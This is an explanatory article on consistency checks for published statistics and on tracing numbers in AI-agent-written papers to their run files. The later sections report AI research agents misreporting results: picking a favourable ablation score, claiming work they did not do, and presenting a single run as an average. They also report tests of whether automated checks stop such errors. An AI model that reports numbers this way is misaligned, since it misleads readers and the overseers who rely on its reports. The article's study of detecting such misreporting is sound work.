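Rounding complicates the check when a mean lies exactly halfway between two printable values. The commentary cites a trial in which two groups of 40 cancer patients had mean self-esteem scores of 5.67 and 5.77. Total scores of 227 and 231 give means of 5.675 and 5.775, which most people round up to 5.68 and 5.78. The commentary therefore counts both reported means as failures, although borderline ones. But software that rounds halves down would print 5.67 and 5.77. Brown and Heathers accept rounding in either direction, so both means pass under their rule, which is fairer when nobody knows which software produced the means. These two means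 are poor evidence against the article, which the journal later retracted over concerns about its data and p-values.

A program that applies the test automatically needs to read the methods section well enough to find the type of data, the number of questions and the number of people each mean is based on. Its report also needs to state these assumptions, as in "impossible if these are whole-number scores from 28 people", so that a reader can check the claim.

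### Standard deviations

Standard deviations of whole numbers also have gaps between their possible values. Suppose 20 people give ratings with a mean of exactly 3.00. The usual formula for the standard deviation, SD, means that the squared distances from the mean add up to SD² × 19. Each distance is a whole number here, so the sum must be whole. It must also be even, because a whole number and its square are either both even or both odd, and the distances themselves add up to zero. Only some standard deviations meet these conditions:

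| Printed SD | Range for the sum of squares | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1.52 | 43.61 to 44.19 | Possible (44) |
| 1.53 | 44.19 to 44.77 | Impossible, no whole number |
| 1.54 | 44.77 to 45.35 | Impossible, 45 is odd |
| 1.55 | 45.35 to 45.94 | Impossible, no whole number |
| 1.56 | 45.94 to 46.53 | Possible (46) |

This test is known as GRIMMER. Anaya (2016), in *The GRIMMER test*, arrived at it differently. He had a computer list the variances (squared standard deviations) of small sets of whole numbers and noticed that their decimals repeat. For five people, for example, the possible variances below 1 are 0, 0.16, 0.24, 0.4, 0.56, 0.64, 0.8 and 0.96, and the same decimals return between 2 and 3. His program compared a reported standard deviation with the stored patterns. In 2018 Aurélien Allard worked out a direct calculation, which the scrutiny package now uses after checking the mean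 with GRIM.

GRIMMER can detect errors in groups where GRIM detects almost none. For 99 people and values reported to two decimals, GRIM detects 1% of random wrong means, while GRIMMER detects 56% of random standard deviations below 1. GRIMMER does much worse with large standard deviations, because taking the square root of the variance brings the possible values closer together. Above a standard deviation of 2, it detects nothing once the group has more than 50 people.

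Results can also fail GRIMMER for innocent reasons. Some authors divide the sum of squares by the number of people instead of one less. With 20 people and a sum of squares of 48, this gives a standard deviation of 1.55, which is impossible under the usual formula. Rounding at an intermediate step can also produce an impossible value. GRIMMER can also miss impossible values because, as Anaya notes, it doesn't account for the limits of a scale. For five people, it accepts a mean of 2.0 and a variance of 100.8, which is possible only if some scores are negative.

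Yes/no data need only a simple formula. If researchers code "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the mean p is the share of people who said yes, and it determines the standard deviation:

SD = √( n/(n − 1) × p × (1 − p) )

DEBIT, the descriptive binary test, checks whether the standard deviation printed for a variable coded as 0 or 1 matches the one implied by its mean and sample size. It is mostly useful for tables of descriptive statistics that include variables such as sex. One example in scrutiny's guide has 1,683 people, a mean of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.35. The unrounded mean could be anything from 0.185 to 0.195, which gives a standard deviation between 0.388 and 0.396, so 0.35 is impossible. Either the standard deviation should be 0.39 or 0.40, or the mean should be 0.14 or 0.15. GRIM couldn't have detected this error because every two-decimal mean is possible in a group of 1,683.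 DEBIT still works in large groups because it checks the mean and standard deviation against each other.

### Accuracy scores in machine learning

Machine learning papers rarely report means of ratings, but their accuracy scores also come from whole-number counts. Suppose researchers test a program that detects a disease on 40 patients who have the disease and 60 who don't. They report a sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) of 0.85, a specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) of 0.90 and an accuracy (the share of all patients it gets right) of 0.89.

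Accuracy is an average of the other two scores, weighted by the share of ill patients π:

accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity

Suppose a paper reports that a program tested on 40 ill and 60 healthy patients had a sensitivity of 0.85, a specificity of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.89. The sensitivity means that the program detected 34 of the ill patients, and the specificity means that it cleared 54 of the healthy ones. It was right about 88 of the 100 patients, so its accuracy was 0.88 and the reported 0.89 is impossible. A checker couldn't prove this without the numbers of ill and healthy patients, because 0.89 lies between the sensitivity and the specificity, as an accuracy must, and after rounding the three scores fit any share of ill patients up to 40%.

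The four counts behind such scores (ill patients detected and missed, healthy patients cleared and wrongly flagged) make up a confusion matrix. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) presents a general test of whether any set of whole-number counts could give all the reported scores after rounding. The test covers 20 kinds of score. The simplest version tries every combination of the numbers of correct verdicts in the two classes. A faster version goes through the possible numbers for the smaller class, works out which numbers for the other class each score would allow, and checks whether any whole number fits all the scores. The faster version is practical for test sets with millions of cases.

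A few scores reported to four decimals can rule out almost every possible result. In one example, a test set has 1,000 positive and 6,000 negative cases, and the paper reports an accuracy of 0.6801, an F1 of 0.4004 and a negative predictive value (the share of negative verdicts that are right) of 0.9401. Only two of the about six million possible combinations of correct positive and negative verdicts match these scores. If the accuracy were 0.6811, no combination would match.

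The researchers had already applied an early version to more than 100 papers on software that traces blood vessels in photographs of the retina. The papers used the same test images, but most of them ranked methods by scores that weren't comparable. Some teams had counted the black area around the round photograph, which is easy to classify correctly, and others had left it out.

Fazekas and Kovács's claim that their test has no false positives holds only if the checker describes the experiment correctly. They acknowledge that a failure means either the scores or the assumed set-up is wrong. The most common pitfall is cross-validation, in which researchers split their data into several parts, test on each part in turn and average the scores. The averages don't have to match any single confusion matrix. In one of Fazekas and Kovács's examples with five parts, the precision averaged over the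 parts is 0.7606, but the precision calculated from the pooled counts of the same predictions is 0.7465. Many papers don't state whether they averaged the scores or pooled the counts.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, deliberately reproduced this false alarm. Their averaged scores failed when the software treated them as coming from one pooled test set, and passed when it treated them as averages. They recommend a separate verdict, "not assessable", for papers that don't give enough information to choose. The test for averaged scores covers only accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and the mean of the last two, because the calculation is too hard for other scores. The researchers' software, *mlscorecheck* (2023), also handles tasks with more than two classes and predictions of quantities. It checks predictions of quantities using fixed relations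 between scores, such as the rule that the root mean square error can never be smaller than the mean absolute error on the same predictions.

### Rebuilding the data

GRIM and its relatives check whether any data set could have produced the reported statistics. SPRITE (sample parameter reconstruction via iterative techniques) builds examples of such data sets. James Heathers, who co-invented GRIM, introduced SPRITE in a HackerNoon article with the example of 20 people rating carrots from 1 to 7. If all of them answer 3, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 0. Raising one answer to 4 and lowering another to 2 leaves the mean at 3 but increases the standard deviation to 0.32. A program repeats such changes at random until it reaches the reported standard deviation, say 1.56, then starts again, producing hundreds of different matching data sets.

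Heathers used SPRITE on a 2012 paper about giving vegetables attractive names in school canteens. Some of its numbers were plainly inconsistent. For example, the children took 17.1 carrots on average, ate 11.3 and left 6.7, which add up to 18.0. He was more interested in a group of 45 children who had received 19.4 carrots on average, with a standard deviation of 19.9. Nobody can receive fewer than zero carrots, so a spread that large requires some very big portions. Heathers generated 500 data sets and concluded that at least one child had probably received about 60 carrots. He bought some carrots to check, and found that 60 weighed between three-quarters of a pound and more than a pound. The journal later retracted the paper.

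The 60 carrots are likely but not certain. The formula for the standard deviation guarantees only that the largest portion was more than 39 carrots. For the largest portion to be close to 39, about half of the children would have had to receive no carrots and the other half almost identical large portions. The summary statistics allow such a data set, but SPRITE rarely produces it by random swaps, so failing to find a data set with SPRITE doesn't prove that none exists.

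A newer method, CLOSURE, lists every data set with a given mean, standard deviation, sample size and range of scores. If the list is empty, the reported numbers are impossible. Jung (2026) provides a program for this in *unsum*. The number of combinations grows quickly with sample size, so the guide to *unsum* suggests using SPRITE when CLOSURE takes too long.

### Carlisle's test of baseline tables

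A table can be hard to believe even if every number in it is possible. The best-known test for this in medicine comes from John Carlisle, an English anaesthetist. It uses a trial report's baseline table, which lists the patients' age, weight, blood pressure and so on before treatment. If the investigators assigned patients to groups at random, any differences between the groups at this stage are due to chance. The null hypothesis is therefore true by design, and the p-values for these differences should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

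Carlisle's method computes a p-value for each baseline variable from the groups' means, standard deviations and sizes, then combines these into one p-value for the trial. It flags trials whose combined value is very close to 0 or 1. At one end the groups differ more than random assignment would explain, and at the other they are suspiciously alike, which can happen when someone invents the numbers and underestimates how much chance varies. In 2012 Carlisle used this method on the trials of Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist, and journals later retracted well over 100 of Fujii's papers.

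In 2017 John Carlisle applied his method, which combines the p-values for baseline differences between a trial's groups, to 5,087 trials from eight journals. If all the trials had been honest and the method's assumptions correct, 10% of the combined p-values would have been within 0.05 of 0 or 1. The share was 15.2% among trials that journals hadn't retracted and 43% among the 72 they had. At a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the method flagged 82 of the 5,015 unretracted trials, when chance alone would produce about one. Fabrication is only one of several possible explanations for the rest. The method also has a weak record of finding known cases at that threshold, since it flagged only 8 of the 72 retracted trials.

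The method assumes that the baseline variables are independent, but they seldom are. Heavy patients tend to have large waists, a high body mass index and high blood pressure. Suppose a trial reports four measures of body size that carry nearly the same information, each with a p-value of 0.10. A common way of combining p-values converts them to z-values, adds these and divides by the square root of their number. This gives a combined p-value of 0.005, although the four results together are hardly more surprising than one. If honest trials reported only four such measures, about 41% of them would have a combined p-value below 0.05 or above 0.95, instead of the expected 10%.

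Rounding mostly makes groups look too similar. Suppose two groups of 100 patients each have a printed mean age of 54 and a standard deviation of 10. If a program treats the means as exact, the difference is zero and the p-value is 1. But the unrounded means could be 53.5 and 54.5, which would give a p-value of 0.48. Three or four variables like this can make an ordinary trial look fabricated. A program can reduce the problem by simulating many genuine trials, rounding their means in the same way and seeing how often the groups look this similar.

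Many investigators balance the groups by age or sex, which makes them more alike than simple randomisation would. A mislabelled column can make the groups look more different than they are. Suppose the mean ages in two groups are 54.0 and 55.4, with a p-value of 0.32. If the standard error of 1.0 is printed under the heading "SD", the p-value calculated from the table is less than 1 in a million billion. Carlisle found 43 unretracted trials with p-values that small. Chance can't explain them, so either some of the printed numbers or labels are wrong or the groups weren't random.

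Unlike GRIM, which an honest and correctly described mean never fails, Carlisle's test can flag an honest baseline table by chance. With a threshold of 1 in 100, a program that checks 5,000 honest trials will flag about 50. The test is therefore a way of choosing which trials to investigate. In 2017 it flagged PREDIMED, a large Spanish trial that had found fewer heart attacks and strokes among people on a Mediterranean diet. Its investigators then found that some sites had put members of the same household on the same diet and that one researcher had assigned diets to whole clinics instead of individual patients. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the paper in 2018 and published a corrected analysis with similar results, stated more cautiously.

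## Whether a number came from the work it describes

AI Scientist-v2, an automated system that runs experiments and writes papers about them, wrote a paper about assigning language models to graphics processors. The paper reported a score of 25.39 for its method, but the code submitted with it scored 22.79. *ScientistOne* (2026), which includes an audit of 75 papers by five such systems, traced the 25.39 to an ablation, a run with part of the method switched off to measure that part's contribution. The model that wrote the paper had received summaries of all the runs and picked the most favourable score.

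A check that uses only the paper can't catch this error. A program can copy 25.39 correctly, the number is a possible score, and it agrees with the rest of the paper as long as the agent used it throughout. The error is in the number's provenance, meaning the run, file and calculation it came from. A sentence has the provenance right if the run and calculation it describes produced its number. Here the number came from another run, so the sentence misattributes it. This resembles checking a claim against the wrong row of a published table, except that the wrong number is already in the paper.

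### Papers that come with their files

Journals publish results but rarely the logs and intermediate files behind them, so a checker usually can't tell from a PDF whether a number came from the work it describes. If the invented trial's statistician counted relapses in an interim data file, only someone with access to the trial's files could discover that. AI research agents do all their work on a computer, which can keep every file they write.

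Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine AI agents 15 unsolved research problems, nearly all from scientists with ties to American national laboratories. They collected 135 submissions, each with a paper, code and logs. The instructions required every number in a paper to trace to a log entry. An AI judge failed 114 of the submissions on research integrity, most often because the paper reported work the agent hadn't done or numbers that contradicted the agent's records. The count depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had another model regrade 30 of the submissions, it passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge had passed 6.

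Files help only if they are complete. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, couldn't audit 92 of 188 repositories of agent-written research, 79 of them because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. Experiment trackers, which record the settings, code version and results of each run, solve part of this problem. But *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a manual edit or a command run outside the tracker leaves no record. For work spread over many machines, *TRACEs* (2026) describes a system that records each file's origins and processing steps inside the file itself.

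### 256 numbers traced by hand

Alfaqeeh and colleagues sampled 256 numbers and labelled each by hand to find out whether unsupported numbers in the benchmark's papers were invented or misattributed. The annotator saw the text around each number and the three best-matching entries from the agent's files, and could open other files.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | The files give this value for the result that the paper describes | 158 |
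| Wrong source | The value occurs only for a different experiment, measure, run or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | No entry in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, such as a tolerance, or the program extracted it by mistake | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were in the files but were not the results the papers described. Correcting for how the team chose its sample lowers the share to 81%. One paper reported an error of 0.045 for its proposed method, but that number was the standard deviation of a different ablation. Another reported a score of 0.9992 for its proposed method that came from a run of the baseline. Other papers reported the result of a single run as the average of three.

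Some of the six missing numbers came from earlier literature, and others seem to be values the agent worked out while writing and never saved, so they weren't necessarily invented.

The split between 47 and 6 is weaker evidence against invention than it looks, because the files contain so many numbers. The team took 1,351 numbers from the papers, raised each by seven units in its last decimal place, and found about 87% of the altered values in the files. So if an agent had made up a plausible number, an annotator would probably have found it in the files and labelled it "wrong source". The 25.39 case is stronger evidence, because the auditors found that score in a summary file from a stage whose results the writing model had received.

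The labels are fairly reliable. Two members of the research team labelled the same 48 numbers and agreed on 94% of them, with a kappa of 0.89. That kappa includes four labels that the first annotator revised after a check against the written rules; without the revisions, it was 0.75.

### Matching a number to its source

Almost any number occurs somewhere in the files, so a program that only searches for the value will accept nearly every number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a checker that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. The checker does not use a language model.

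The checker extracts every number with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent from the paper's LaTeX source. It skips plain integers because most are counts, years or section numbers. For a number in a sentence, it keeps the words in the surrounding 160 characters. For a number in a table, it keeps the row label, column header and caption. It then indexes every value in the agent's result files and logs, along with its labels. It skips the agent's notes, code and drafts because a number can appear there without an experiment having produced it.

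**Value match.** A value u in the files matches a number v printed with d decimals if

|λu − v| ≤ 0.5 × 10^−d

where λ is 1 or, for percentages, either 1 or 100, so that 8.04% matches 0.0804. This is the ordinary rounding interval.

**Context overlap.** The checker scores each match by how many words the two contexts share:

score = shared words / (√(words in either context) × √(words in the paper's context))

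Suppose the checker takes ten words from the sentence and five from the file entry, and four words appear in both. Together they contain 11 different words, so the score is 4/(√11 × √10) = 0.38. An entry with four words, one of them shared, would score 0.09. The checker leaves out long lists of raw data, keeps the highest-scoring match, and requires a score of at least 0.12.

**Decoy values.** A file with hundreds of similar results can give a high score by chance. The checker therefore repeats the search with ten false values close to the real one. It changes the last decimal place by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in each direction, so 0.4583 gets decoys from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It then computes

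p = (1 + decoys that score at least as high as the real value) / (1 + number of decoys)

and requires p to be at most 0.1. With ten decoys, the real value has to beat all of them, which gives p = 1/11 = 0.09. A single decoy that does as well raises p to 0.18.

A number that passes all three tests is "certified". It is "untraced" if no suitable entry has the value, and "unattributed" if the value occurs but fails one of the other tests.

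In one paper, an agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The value matched two entries, and the better match, 0.87487, was labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits" and scored 0.38. No decoy scored as high, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for one of its models. That value occurred 24 times in the agent's files, so a simple search would have accepted it. But the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, and the checker left the number unattributed. The annotators labelled 0.8749 "traceable" and 0.1000 "wrong source".

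### What a missing certificate means

The table shows what each test adds, using the 211 labelled numbers that report a result. The last column gives the share of the altered values that each version accepted.

| Version | Numbers accepted | Of these, traceable | Altered values accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value match only | 208 | 158 | 87% |
| Value match and context overlap | 103 | 95 | 19% |
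| All three tests | 85 | 78 | 1.3% |

Most of the protection against misattribution comes from the context score. The decoys leave precision on the labelled numbers at 92% and lower recall somewhat, but they make it much harder for an invented number to pass.

The checker did not certify 126 of the 211 numbers, but people had labelled 80 of those 126 as traceable. Treating a missing certificate as an error would therefore wrongly reject 80 numbers to catch 46 bad ones. In a closer look at 37 of the traceable numbers it missed, the checker had found the right entry for 13, but the score was just under the threshold, often because the sentence contained several numbers and therefore many unrelated words. For another 18, the wrong entry scored best. For the other six, the decoys scored as well as the real value, as happens in large grids of similar results.

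Claude Opus 5.5, a language model given the same text and file entries as the annotators, accepted 95% of the traceable numbers but also 19 of the 47 with the wrong source. The checker certified only 7 of all 53 unsupported numbers. Of 129 numbers the team hadn't used for tuning, the model and the checker both accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. It makes sense to trust a number that both accept, and to use the model's verdict on the others to decide which a person should check first.

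Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on every number in 99 of the papers. It certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. The team concludes that the two OpenAI agents report more traceable numbers, because the checker's recall in the team's labelled sample was the same for Sol as for the others. But this can't explain the whole gap, because if 92% of the certified numbers are right, the checker found at least 70% of Astra's traceable numbers, twice its estimated recall of 35% for the whole benchmark. Astra's files are probably easier to match, perhaps because their labels use the same words as its papers. Only four of the 99 papers were Astra's.

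### A recipe for each number

A checker that starts from a finished paper has to guess where each number came from. The agent that typed the number knows, or should. PaperAnchor, the program by Nguyen and Bagci, therefore makes the agent write down the calculation as a few lines of Python, called a recipe. In the invented trial, the writer would type "relapses fell by 30%", add the invisible tag `\src{relapse_cut}`, and supply this:

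```python
@source("relapse_cut", means="relative fall in relapses, all randomised patients (%)")
def relapse_cut():
    patients = load("results/patients.json")
    def risk(group):
        relapsed = [p["relapsed"] for p in patients if p["group"] == group]
        return sum(relapsed) / len(relapsed)
    return 100 * (1 - risk("drug") / risk("none"))
```

Whenever the agent edits the paper, PaperAnchor reruns the recipes and passes a number only if it meets three rules:

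1. The recipe's unrounded result must round to the printed number. The program does the rounding, which exposes an agent that simply cut off the last digits.
2. The recipe must read at least one data file from outside the paper's folder. Every file it reads must have existed, unchanged, when the writing session began, and none may be a prose note. An agent therefore can't write a number into a new file and then cite the file.
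3. The recipe may not contain the printed number or call a rounding function.

A new or changed number without a tag also fails, unless it is a whole number below 10. When a number fails a recalculation, the agent receives the recipe's result and an instruction to check that the recipe calculates what the sentence claims and, if so, to correct the sentence, not the recipe.

To compare PaperAnchor with other checks, Nguyen and Bagci had AI agents revise papers about ten real research projects, and the agents added or changed 1,192 numbers. They drew 300 of these at random. People recalculated 122 of the 300 from the raw data, including every number that looked doubtful, and found 16 errors. PaperAnchor caught 14 of the errors, and a lookup of stored values caught 3. Each wrongly flagged about one in eight correct numbers.

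The lookup did badly because most of the new numbers were fresh calculations, such as an average over a subset of a test's questions. No file contained these values, so the lookup flagged correct work. It also accepted wrong numbers that happened to match a stored value. Each repository held between 3,217 and 579,052 values. When the researchers shifted every decimal number in the papers, 91% of the shifted numbers still found a plausible match, compared with 95% of the real ones. A decoy test didn't help, because it also rejected 93% of the real numbers.

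The lookup was the team's own earlier design, and a better one might have caught more. The model that had written each draft also wrote its recipes afterward, which makes the test a little artificial. Many of PaperAnchor's false alarms had simple causes, such as a missing tag or a recipe that read a prose note.

### When the check runs

Agents often revise a paper several times to raise the score that a reviewing model gives it. If wrong numbers lowered the score, the agent would have a reason to fix them. Nguyen and Bagci tested whether they do by changing five numbers in each of 60 recent papers to contradict the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong values, but the average score fell by only 1.6 to 3.3 points out of 100, depending on the model. Two reviews of the same unaltered paper differed by 2.0 to 4.8 points.

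The quotations don't show how often the reviewers noticed an error, since a model can repeat a wrong number in its summary without detecting the error. The scores were also insensitive to much larger changes. Deleting the experiments and all the tables lowered the score by about 6 points with Claude Opus 5.5 and 2.5 with Sonnet 5.5, and did not lower it with Haiku 5.5. Such scores give an agent little reason to correct its numbers.

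The researchers then tested when a separate check should run. They inserted up to six errors into each of 24 papers. Two were slips in the last digit, and the other four made the paper's own method look 6% to 13% better. They chose those four because an agent trying to please a reviewer might keep them. Sonnet 5.5 then revised every paper under seven arrangements.

| Arrangement | Seeded errors left per paper | Agent's steps per paper |
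|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| The agent may run the check | 2.96 | 6.6 |
| The system refuses some edits at random, without checking | 2.71 | 16.5 |
| Opus 5.5 audits the finished paper | 0.12 | 14.0 |
| The check runs after every edit and reports failures | 0 | 8.7 |
| The check blocks any edit that fails | 0 | 19.9 |
| The program fills in each number from its recipe | 0 | 7.8 |

Telling the agent it could run the check made almost no difference. When the check ran automatically, no errors remained in any paper; a simple message worked as well as blocking the edit and took fewer than half the steps. The last arrangement is an old idea from tools such as knitr and Quarto, which insert calculated results into a document so that nobody has to type them.

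When the check ran automatically, the agent also corrected every flattering error, even when instructed not to weaken the paper's headline results. It could have changed a recipe to produce the wrong number, but it never did. Haiku and Opus also left no errors when the messages were automatic. When the check was optional, Haiku left 0.83 errors per paper and Opus left none, and both took about five times as many steps as Sonnet. So whether an optional check is enough seems to depend on the agent.

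The zeros mainly show that the agents obeyed the check's messages. Every seeded error was in a number that already had a correct recipe, and the researchers counted it as fixed when the printed number matched that recipe again, so an agent that obeyed every message was bound to score perfectly. The experiment gives little evidence about errors in the recipes themselves. The rules also reduced the new numbers agents added, from about 31 per paper to between 10 and 13.

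### Audits of finished papers

Other programs use a finished paper's files to test its results. *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, presents a program of the same name in which a coding agent lists every numerical result, compares each with the code and logs, and runs the code if reading it isn't enough. The program examined 6,978 claims in 144 papers written by AI systems or with AI as the main author. It verified 50.0%, couldn't settle 28.8% and labelled 21.2% "fabricated".

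That label covers any mismatch between a paper and its code or results, including honest mistakes. In most cases the code did something other than the experiment in the paper, such as using fixed values where the paper described a measurement. Agents misreported results in only 206 claims, or 3%, and 86% of those claims conflicted with the agent's own stored records. In one paper, an agent wrote that a measure had changed by about 10 percentage points when its results file gave 2.2. Copying the result directly from the file would have avoided this mistake.

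Using Claude Code as its coding agent, FabScore found 144 problems in 30 papers, and human experts confirmed 142 of them, a precision of 98.6%. The researchers didn't measure recall, because finding every problem by hand would take too long, but it appears to be low. With Codex as the agent, FabScore flagged 337 problems in the same papers, and the experts confirmed 270. Unless the two agents divided the papers into claims very differently, Claude Code found at most 53% of the real problems. The 21.2% rate came from Claude Code, so it is probably too low.

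ReAgent, the program by Shen and colleagues, first compares the paper's description of the method with the code, without running anything, and then reruns the experiments. On the 96 repositories that could be audited, both of its verdicts were right for 70.8%, compared with 35.4% for Codex working alone with the same model. Most of the errors came from comparing the paper with the code. People found a mismatch in 28 repositories, while the published scores imply that ReAgent flagged 39, 23 of them correctly.

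A rerun can also fail for reasons unrelated to the paper's numbers. In the *ScientistOne* audit, five of the 15 programs submitted by one system crashed because they relied on missing helper files. Some scores also vary from run to run. The auditors ran each evaluation five times and accepted a difference of up to 1%, or up to three standard deviations if that was larger.

The same team's system, also called ScientistOne, links every number it writes to a line in its log. In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers (98.1%) matched the line they cited, but the team counted any two values within 5% of each other as a match. Under that rule, an accuracy of 84.8% would pass when the log has 81.8%. PaperAnchor's rounding rule is meant to catch this kind of error.

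### The right calculation of the wrong quantity

PaperAnchor missed two of the 16 errors that people found. In both cases, the recipe ran correctly on the real data but calculated something slightly different from what the sentence described. One recipe counted 14 data series where the sentence meant the 12 distinct ones. The other divided by the wrong total and gave a rate of 19.6% instead of 19.7%.

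Other ways of testing provenance have the same weakness. The checker by Alfaqeeh's team relies on the labels in the files, so it can certify a number if a script calculates the wrong quantity and saves it under the right name. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *VeriLoop*. An agent's script was meant to calculate the error within separate segments of the data but divided by the size of the whole data set. Every error figure in the report was therefore wrong but matched the log. Their program, which traces numbers to logs and scans code for suspicious patterns, found no problem. It also flagged two sound reports, one of them because the agent had written "1.4598 percentage points below" where the log had −1.4598.

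Rerunning a paper's code can reproduce the reported number even when the code doesn't do what the paper describes. Shen and colleagues found this mismatch in eight of 33 repositories that reproduced their reported results. One paper credited an improvement to a particular way of adding features to the data, but its code used a different technique.

Catching such errors requires comparing what the code calculates with what the sentence says. ReAgent found seven of the eight cases by reading the code. In the VeriLoop tests, Codex found the wrong divisor in every attempt, while Claude Sonnet missed it in all six of its attempts. PaperAnchor's recipes at least make the comparison easier, because each includes a one-line description of what it calculates. In the trial's recipe, the description "all randomised patients" would alert a reader that the number doesn't match a sentence about patients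 who completed treatment.

The reader should work out the number before looking at the recipe. In an early test by Nguyen and Bagci, auditing models that could read the recipes reported 40 errors. Other models repeated the audit without seeing the recipes and disagreed with 17 of those reports. In about ten of the 17, the first auditor had followed a recipe that calculated a similar but different quantity, and so rejected a number that may well have been right.

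Opus 5.5, auditing finished papers on its own, caught 12 of the 16 errors that people had found. It missed some that PaperAnchor caught, such as a gain of −3.05% printed as −3.0%, which it rated almost certainly correct. Flagging every number that failed either check would have caught all 16 errors, with 31 false alarms among the 122 numbers that people recalculated.

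## What a flag or a pass proves

A reader might conclude that the paper on the invented trial is wrong because a program flagged its p-value of 0.048, or that the drug cut relapses by 30% because another program passed that claim. Both conclusions depend on premises that the programs haven't tested.

### From a flag to a wrong paper

"The check flagged it, so the paper is wrong" needs four premises:

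1. The program read the paper correctly.
2. The rule it applied fits what the authors did.
3. A correct paper would have passed.
4. The error affects what the paper claims.

A checker can flag a correct claim because the paper was converted to text incorrectly. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker built on GPT-5 that looks for objective mistakes in published AI papers. One paper correctly stated that the error of an estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. The conversion software lost the square root sign, and the checker reported the remaining 1/n as a mistake.

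The second premise fails when the program lacks context. Corrected and one-sided tests cause false alarms in statcheck, and scores averaged over several questions cause them in GRIM. Language models can also raise false alarms by treating a field's conventions as rules. One paper in the audit precisely defined Z as a list of probabilities, but the checker flagged the definition as wrong because other papers usually use z for something else.

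Whether the third premise holds depends on the test. No correct paper fails GRIM if the user has described the data properly, but Carlisle's test of baseline tables and a language model's judgement will always flag some sound papers.

The fourth premise is often false even when the flag is right. Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged a paper that gave 500 optimisation steps in the text and 1,000 in a table. One of the numbers must be wrong, but the slip is minor. The researchers confirmed 263 of the checker's flags and classed 86 of them as substantive, meaning that they could change a result or mislead a typical reader. The checker classed 76 as substantive, and only 62 were on both lists.

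### Why half of the flags can be false

Suppose a program checks 1,000 papers, of which 5% contain a serious error. It catches 80% of the papers with errors and raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound ones. It will flag 40 of the 50 bad papers and about 48 of the 950 sound ones. More than half of the flagged papers are therefore sound, although the program classifies 94% of all the papers correctly.

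In general, if b is the share of papers with an error, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate,

share of flags that are right = b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

With the same program, the result depends heavily on b:

| Papers with a serious error | True flags per 1,000 papers | False flags per 1,000 papers | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 5% | 40 | 48 | 46% |
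| 20% | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 50% | 400 | 25 | 94% |

The last row resembles a benchmark in which half of the claims are wrong, so a checker that does very well on a benchmark can perform poorly on a journal's archive, where fewer claims are wrong. The false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.5% for nine out of ten flags to be right when 5% of papers are bad. A second check with the same error rates would also help, leaving 32 true flags and two or three false ones, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. For example, two programs that use the same text converter would both miss a square root sign that the converter dropped.

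Published false-alarm rates are easy to misread because researchers define them in two ways. heise online's *No more calculation errors?* gives a rate of about 10% for the Black Spatula Project, which uses language models to look for errors in papers. That could mean that 10% of its flags are wrong, which would make a flag strong evidence of an error. It could also mean that the project flags 10% of sound papers, in which case only 30% of its flags would be right, given the other figures above.

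The chance of a false flag also grows with the number of checks per paper. A program that wrongly flags 1% of correct numbers will flag at least one number in about 40% of papers that contain 50 numbers, all correct. Bianchi and colleagues' reviewers rejected 53 (17%) of the 316 flags they examined. Those 316 flags came from 60 papers, so the checker averaged nearly one wrong flag per paper.

### What a checker owes to authors

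In November 2026 a widely shared post on X announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had identified nearly 1,000 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The accompanying website listed 872. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports what Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, found when he looked at a few. The first concerned a 2015 paper on the chemical make-up of galaxies. Claude thought the paper's simulations matched observations only if one mixed different calibrations. Torrey found the paper's wording perhaps generous but supported by evidence. Claude's proposed correction relied on a single calibration, a practice the field generally avoids. Torrey had little reason to protect the paper's claim, since he had co-written a paper critical of it.

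Torrey examined too few of the flags to estimate how many are wrong. Durrett also shows that the announcement misled readers about the audit's scope. The project had audited 50,000 papers, but only for such things as plagiarism and retractions, and found very little. The 872 errors came from the 659 papers it checked in detail, most of which it chose in a later pass.

Another audit appeared shortly before the American midterm elections. An anonymous author had two AI agents redo the analyses of the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, and a third agent check the results. The audit listed several problems, and the economist Tyler Cowen publicised it on his blog. Zucman called the promotion a hit job. Kelkar (2026), in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*, points out that the author shared no data or code, so nobody could tell whether the economists or the agents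 had made the mistakes. Kelkar is a colleague of both economists at Berkeley, but that doesn't weaken the objection.

News coverage can make such accusations worse. 程 (2026) claims in the headline *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* that 99.2% of papers in top journals have problems. The figure comes from Bianchi and colleagues, whose checker flagged at least one possible mistake in 2,481 of 2,500 papers, though most of the mistakes were minor. *AI will soon be able to audit all published research* (Victoria University of Wellington, 2025) had already warned that people may take the results of mass audits as proof that science is broken.

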